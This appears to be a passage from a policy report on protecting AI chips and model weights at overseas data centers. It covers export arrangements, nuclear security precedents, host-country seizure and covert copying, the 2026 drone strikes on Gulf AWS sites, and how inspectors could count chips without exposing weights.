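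### What the arrangements protect

| Arrangement | Protection for chips | Protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | Limits on customers and use, details secret | Plans for a later phase, details secret |
| Data Center Validated End User program, now repealed | Inventory reports, site reviews, limits on transfers | General cybersecurity plan |
| Gulf chip licenses | Security and reporting duties, details secret | Not known |
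| November 2026 rule | Limits on buyers and remote customers | None, and it repealed an earlier control on exporting weights |
| British and EU rules | General site security and incident reports | General cybersecurity |

Current arrangements protect chips more than model weights, but the protections for chips are mostly meant to keep them from reaching the wrong customer. None of the published terms requires the fences, sealed racks and independent counts that a treaty partner would want. For weights, none sets requirements close to RAND's higher security levels or limits how fast data may leave a site.

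American policy on weights has loosened. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced private models, partly to keep them in secure places. The March 2026 draft left weights out, and the November rule formally removed the control. This may not have changed much in practice, since the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule and developers still have their own reasons to protect weights abroad.

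Published inspections of these arrangements by anyone independent of the companies and governments involved are hard to find. American officials may have visited the Gulf sites and found everything in order, but if so, they haven't released their findings, and a rival government would have no reason to take their word for it. Publishing the number of visits, the share of chips counted and the number of unexplained gaps would give other governments far more information than the word "rigorous" does, while revealing little to a thief.

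### What nuclear security suggests

Governments have already helped one another protect nuclear material, which is more dangerous than chips. When a country requests a review, the IAEA sends a team of foreign experts to assess how it protects this material. The experts compare the country's laws and practices with international guidance and tour selected sites, usually finishing in about two weeks. The IAEA carried out roughly 100 of these reviews between the mid-1990s and the end of 2023.

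The report stays confidential unless the country publishes it, and the IAEA can't punish the country for ignoring the advice. This makes it easier for a government to admit a weakness. It might let foreign experts see a badly guarded gate, for example, if it knew that thieves and journalists wouldn't find out. But confidentiality also makes the reviews unsuitable as proof for a rival. The IAEA keeps them separate from its safeguards inspections.

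Data centers need the same separation. An operator is more likely to tell an adviser about a broken camera if the adviser won't report it to the office that approves its next shipment. A voluntary review service could start without a treaty, using security experts from several countries, and might suit host countries that distrust American inspectors. It could also help protect weights by examining network security and staff screening, but a separate team would still have to count the chips.

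The larger precedent began after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Russia had about 600 tonnes of weapons-usable nuclear material outside its warheads, often in buildings with weak locks, poor records and unpaid guards. The United States feared that insiders would sell it. American and Russian laboratories began working together to secure the material, and the US Department of Energy paid for better doors, alarms, radiation detectors and computerized inventories.

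By September 2006, the United States had spent about $2.2 billion to secure nuclear material and warheads in Russia and other countries, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). That is less than the price of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example. The Energy Department counted 175 buildings as secure, but GAO found that some had received only the first, quick improvements.

Those quick improvements were probably the best value, because workers could brick up a window or install a detector at a door long before engineers finished a full security system. There is no publicly confirmed theft of a bomb's worth of material from an upgraded Russian site, though nobody knows how many thefts the upgrades prevented.

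Buying equipment was easier than getting people to use it. In 2001 GAO reported that its staff had found the gate to one storage site open and unattended. When they set off metal detectors at another site, the guards didn't respond. Russia also kept Americans out of some of its most sensitive buildings, so the two sides sometimes had to rely on photographs and written assurances that the work was complete.

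The cooperation ended for political reasons. The main legal agreement expired in 2013, and the two countries replaced it with a narrower one. Russia annexed Crimea the following year, relations collapsed, and Congress moved to restrict funding. In December 2014, Russia told American officials that it would no longer accept help securing most of its nuclear sites and would pay for the work itself.

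Several parts of this program would suit data centers. Technical staff can begin with small repairs while diplomats are still negotiating. Inspectors should test whether guards respond to alarms, since a receipt for a new camera is weak evidence of security. The host country should pay some of the running costs from the start, so that security continues after foreign funding ends.

The comparison has limits. The United States and Russia both wanted to stop third parties from stealing the material. The program wasn't meant to stop Russia from using its own plutonium, so it doesn't show how to stop a host country from using the chips on its soil. Data centers also change much faster than nuclear storage sites. An operator may replace its servers after five years, so a security system built around one type of rack can soon be out of date.

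Host countries keep needing new chips, which gives them a reason to invite the exporting country back, at least until they find another supplier. The exporting country lacked this advantage in Russia, but it should still expect to lose access at short notice. A complete first count, with each chip's physical fingerprint taken at the factory, would remain useful after the inspectors left, because if they were ever allowed back, they could check whether the same chips were still there.

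## What if the host country is the thief, or inspection leaks secrets?

Cooperation between an operator and a host country assumes that the host wants to prevent theft. If it doesn't, its police may help the thieves instead of stopping them. A host could seize a site openly, or it could secretly copy weights and alter hardware. A well-meaning host can also fail to protect a site. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Foreign inspectors make some of these dangers easier to spot, but they may also spy on the site.

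### When the host seizes a site

An open seizure is hard to miss, because the cameras go dark and soldiers turn the inspectors away. North Korea did something similar in December 2002, when it removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its main nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. Other governments knew within days, but they didn't stop North Korea from testing its first bomb almost four years later.

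A seized data center would probably leave them much less time. Published estimates of how long it would take to move and reconnect a large AI cluster are hard to find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists a related question, how long it would take to build an AI data center, as one that still needs research.

The table below gives a rough estimate for the removal. It assumes two people need half an hour to take out an eight-chip server, 20 pairs work around the clock, and a truck carries 20 tonnes. The last column uses the slower training assumptions from the earlier examples.

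| H100s | Time to remove | Truckloads | Power needed at the new site, before cooling | Running time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 1 | 1.3 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 31 hours | About 8 | 13 megawatts | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 13 days | About 80 | 130 megawatts | 7 hours |

Reconnecting the servers would probably take longer than removing them, because technicians have to attach and test the power, cooling and network links. A host could prepare a building for 1,000 chips in advance without attracting much attention, but a building for 100,000 would be much harder to hide.

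But a host that seizes a large site could use the chips where they are and break the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP within a day. It would need training code, data, engineers and control of the servers. The operator's staff might refuse to help, but a host that had planned the seizure could have everything it needed ready. Monitoring would then give other governments a few hours' warning but no way to stop the training run.

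Prevention therefore depends on what the host expects to lose. The exporting country can refuse to sell it more chips, and the seized ones will fail over time and fall behind newer models. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, chips made three years later will be about four times as efficient. Other governments can also impose sanctions or freeze the host's foreign investments. These penalties should worry a country like the UAE, which wants to stay in the AI business for decades. They are much less likely to deter a government that believes one training run will give it a decisive advantage.

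Remote disabling would work faster. Scher and Thiergart mention chips that would need an operating license from an international regulator, which could let the license lapse after a seizure. With a one-week license, 100,000 H100s could still perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations before they stopped, 24 times the draft's ceiling. A license that ran out after a set number of operations would be safer. Either kind needs a lock that a state can't remove from chips in its possession, and existing chips probably don't have one.

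Other states could also threaten to sabotage the site. Barnett and Scher describe a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects this way, and they rate its risk of war as high. The threat works only if countries can see what their rivals are building, so it becomes less effective once the inspectors have left.

Weights are easier than chips to protect from an open seizure. The operator can store them encrypted, hold the keys in another country, and stop supplying the keys if soldiers seize the site. Once the machines lost power, the soldiers would have only encrypted files, but they could still get the weights if they reached the machines while the model was running. The safest design would have servers shut down and wipe their memory unless they received a fresh key every few hours, so that nobody on site had to make that decision at gunpoint.

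### Two governments' claims on one building

A host country can also take control with a court order. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that local law may let governments compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. Even a close ally's laws may conflict with American interests.

The operator's home country has a claim too, because international law recognizes a state's authority over its citizens and companies abroad as well as over what happens on its territory. If a host ordered an American operator to keep serving a customer that the United States had ordered it to cut off, the company would have to break one country's law, risking either a fine from the United States or the arrest of its technicians by the host.

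Conflicts like this could affect a large share of the world's computing. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. They call operators "jurisdictional hooks", meaning that a government can use its authority over a company to reach that company's data centers abroad. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their value, and 56 percent of the value of projects reported to involve AI. Another estimate puts 54 percent of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. Richardson and colleagues combine the two:

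share within reach of US law = 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This figure is rough. It uses investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and projects worth 36 percent of the total had no identified operator. Information on Chinese data centers was scarce, which could make the American share look too large. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf agreements.

Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim isn't the same as control. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off the power and generators at one site after the March 2026 strikes, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn them back on. Cutting the power was sensible in a fire, but it is also a small example of how local officials can control whether a site runs, whatever American law says.

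If the US government tells it to, an American operator can still remotely close a customer's account, withhold encryption keys or report which chips it has lost contact with. US legal authority over the operator is therefore fairly useful against a forbidden customer, but much less useful against the host's army.

Governments could agree in advance whose orders apply. Estonia keeps backup copies of important state records in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" with legal protections similar to an ordinary embassy's. A room holding a developer's weights could have a similar status, with an exception allowing inspectors to count the chips. However, Luxembourg has little reason to break into Estonia's servers, so the arrangement hasn't been tested with a host that badly wants the data. For weights, its main benefit would be that any entry by the host would clearly breach the agreement.

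### Quiet copying and tampering

A host that secretly steals weights can keep the investment, the chip supply and the developer's trust. It can send intelligence officers to work as cleaners or electricians, and its customs service can open equipment before it reaches the site. Counting the chips wouldn't reveal any of this. Brookings also warns of covert access that lets an intruder watch or manipulate the AI systems.

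Chips with built-in encryption help, but they protect better against hackers than against whoever holds the machine. A chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, so a readable copy exists inside it. A hacker sees only what the software exposes. Someone with physical access can also measure the chip's electrical behavior, disturb it to cause errors or take it apart. They can practice on identical chips for months, and a state can afford to ruin a few. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the protected computing modes in existing chips would stop a well-resourced state.

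The operator can bring in staff from its home country. Keeping two of them beside the racks at all times takes about ten people, which costs little compared with the hardware. Their presence makes it much harder for anyone to visit the racks in secret. But they depend on the host for visas and live under its surveillance, so its intelligence service has plenty of time to find one whose debts or secrets it can exploit.

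Tamper-proof enclosures would also help once engineers finish developing them, but each side would need assurance that the manufacturer hadn't built in a backdoor. The host would have a similar worry about a sealed foreign machine on its territory that it wasn't allowed to examine.

Keeping the most valuable weights out of the country is the most reliable protection. Serving users from abroad delays answers, which is the usual argument against doing so, but someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would barely notice. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometers from the eastern United States, so a signal through fiber needs at least 110 milliseconds for the round trip, and perhaps twice that on real routes. The delay matters more for live speech or for controlling machines. A developer could serve those uses from a local site with a smaller or older model, whose theft would do less damage.

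Hosts have good reasons to dislike these measures. At a conference in November 2026, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, said data centers must be secured "as sovereign assets from the first design drawing." He adds in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that protection has to extend to every vendor with remote access. An American company in Virginia that can withhold the keys is one of those vendors. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research that compares a country in this position to one that can't build its own fighter aircraft and buys them from a supplier that can cut it off.

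The host and the foreign developer could divide the site. The host would hold the keys for its own models and government data, the developer would hold the keys for its weights, and neither could enter the other's area alone. Inspectors could count the chips in both areas. This wouldn't satisfy a host that wants the best models under its own control, and a developer that agrees to this should assume the host can copy them.

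### A willing host under attack

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the US military, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. Neither host country wanted the data centers damaged.

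The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting did further damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the company's guards, fences, cameras and alarms are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles. AWS divides each region into zones so that one can take over if another fails. This works well for a local fire or power cut, but all the zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other, so an attacker with long-range drones can reach them all.

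AWS first said recovery would take at least a day (Fox Business, *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*). In mid-September it said it couldn't restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then the Bahrain site had also come under cruise missile attack (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*).

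AWS had urged customers in March to restore their backups in other regions, and by September most had resumed work elsewhere. Those without a usable copy outside the region had few options. The database company MongoDB warned its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that workloads in Bahrain could not be moved to another region or backed up and restored. Customers should therefore copy their data out of the region before an attack. This is easy for model weights, since a developer can keep an encrypted copy on another continent, though each copy needs the same protection as the original.

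Nobody can quickly evacuate the chips from a large site, since moving 100,000 H100s would take about 80 truckloads on roads that might be under fire. News reports of the strikes don't mention any loss of AI chips or model weights, and the damaged sites provided general cloud services. A similar strike on an AI data center would still create an opening for theft. Inspectors would probably leave, and firefighters and repair crews would come and go without the usual checks. Afterward, a dishonest operator could claim that 1,000 missing chips had burned, and inspectors would have to search the wreckage before recording them as destroyed.

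The UAE is reconsidering its largest AI project, a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials will probably spread most of the project across the country and are considering air defenses and putting some buildings underground or inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, said the work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. Iran's armed forces named the site as a potential target in a video in April, but no strike had followed as of June.

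Spreading the chips across several sites would limit the damage from one attack, but it would take more inspectors. It would also make it hard to train one model across the sites if they limited outgoing data. A site inside a mountain might suit everyone better, because a tunnel with one or two entrances is easy to guard and monitor. But a secret extension would be harder to spot by satellite, so inspectors would need to check the floor plan carefully.

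### The debate over building frontier sites abroad

The first argument for building abroad is electricity. A large AI site can need gigawatts of power, and connecting to the American grid can take years in some places. Brookings notes that several American states are considering bans on new data centers and that some counties already have them. Gulf countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and money from their sovereign wealth funds. Supporters of the Gulf deals also argue that a country that can't get American chips will turn to China. Another argument, based on Richardson and colleagues' findings, is that Washington has some legal influence over an American operator abroad that it wouldn't have over a local one.

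Most of these points have counterarguments. Brookings says the United States already connects data centers to power faster than most countries. Gulf power also has limits. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus could eventually use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand.

Brookings also worries that if American developers came to rely on a few foreign sites, the hosts could use that reliance in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States might end up promising to defend them. It compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it doubts that data centers will become as concentrated. It adds that no agreement with a host can guarantee a building's physical safety. Reinforced walls and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

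The Brookings paper sets out questions for a nine-month project and isn't meant to settle them. Its funding comes from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers around the world. Still, its suggestion that governments decide which kinds of work can go in which countries seems more useful than a general yes or no.

Training doesn't need to be close to users, so a frontier developer gives up little speed by training its best model at home, if it can get enough power there. Running less valuable models abroad is a more reasonable risk, especially in countries that would lose a lot from a seizure. The host may object that it supplies land and electricity, and risks missile attacks, in return for second-best models. Developers may also be hesitating. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease for its expected fifth of the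 Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" on its work with the UAE.

### What inspectors could learn

Inspectors who come to count chips could also gather secrets. Baker expects chip users to worry that inspections would let in spies and saboteurs. Weights are at risk mainly from devices that someone brings in and leaves behind. Algorithmic secrets are easier to pick up by looking. A screen might show the name of an experiment, and the network cabling can reveal how a developer divides up a training run. The draft treaty would require countries to declare some of those network links in its register anyway.

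The register would also show rivals where to attack. Baker replies that states have accepted this risk before, since nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Secrecy may not offer much protection anyway. According to Reuters, the Iranian video showed the Abu Dhabi site's location on a map, though that location wasn't public at the time.

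A shared camera that sends footage abroad is another connection out of the building. If a thief can get the weights to the camera, a high-definition video stream at 4 megabits per second could carry out a terabyte in 23 days. Sending one 100-kilobyte photograph a minute instead would stretch that to 19 years, but 1,000 such cameras together would need only about a week. The cameras should therefore have their own network, with no link to the servers. The footage could stay on site in a recorder that the operator and inspectors can open only together.

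### Counting chips without exposing weights

Arms control treaties already let inspectors see some things and not others. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection can cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and let only certain inspectors into some areas. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors who wanted a photograph of something suspicious had to ask their escort to take it. The escort used an instant camera, and each side got a copy.

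At a data center, an inspection could work like this:

1. The inspectors follow a fixed route past covered screens and network equipment, then pick a server at random.
2. While they keep the rack in sight, the operator moves the server's work elsewhere, removes its drives and wipes its memory.
3. A technician opens the server, and the inspectors check the chips' identities and run their test computation.
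4. The operator searches the server for planted devices before reconnecting it.

The inspectors never touch a machine that holds weights. They watch the rack during the wipe to keep the operator from using the delay to swap the server. Checking 37 servers would give a good chance of catching a scattered theft of 1,000 chips, and would take 0.3 percent of the example site out of service. A training run might have to pause while spare servers took over.

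The inspection equipment needs checking too. The operator fears that the inspectors' scanner contains a hidden radio, while the inspectors fear that the operator will alter it to give false results. The inspectors can address both concerns by bringing two or more identical scanners. The operator picks one at random to take apart, and the inspectors use another that has never left their sight. If the operator finds something hidden, everyone will know that the inspectors put it there. Taking a scanner apart is less likely to reveal a flaw deep inside a chip, so the scanner should be as simple as possible.

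With these precautions, inspectors could probably count chips at most sites without exposing the weights. They only need to confirm that the right chips are present, which they can do on a server with no weights on it. The operator would still have to accept revealing a few minor secrets, including roughly how large the site is and perhaps something about its design.

The hardest case is a site built to SL5, where even most of the developer's own employees can't enter the rooms that hold the weights. No developer would let an inspector from a rival state into such a room while it was in use. Inspectors could instead count the chips before installation, seal every opening except the guarded entrance, and watch everything that came out. They could recount the chips when the operator emptied the room for an upgrade. Between counts, the rival state would have to trust the door controls for years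 at a time, so it would have weaker assurance than regular sampling provides.

Checking what the chips are doing is much more sensitive than counting them. Scher and Thiergart describe having a verifier repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the results match. The verifier would need the developer's code and data, so they propose doing this in a data center that every party trusts not to leak them. They call this "a tall order". Each side would have to examine the building, the chips and the software, and a single hidden flaw could expose both countries' secrets. Such a facility would take years to develop, but counting chips can start before it is ready.

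In Scher and Thiergart's more promising option, inspectors would check how the chips are connected instead of examining code. They would confirm that the operator had divided its chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry written answers but not the updates needed to train one large model across many groups. At the slower speed used earlier, a single group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so occasional inspections would be enough. The slow links would also delay anyone trying to copy the weights out, so the operator would have its own reason to install them.
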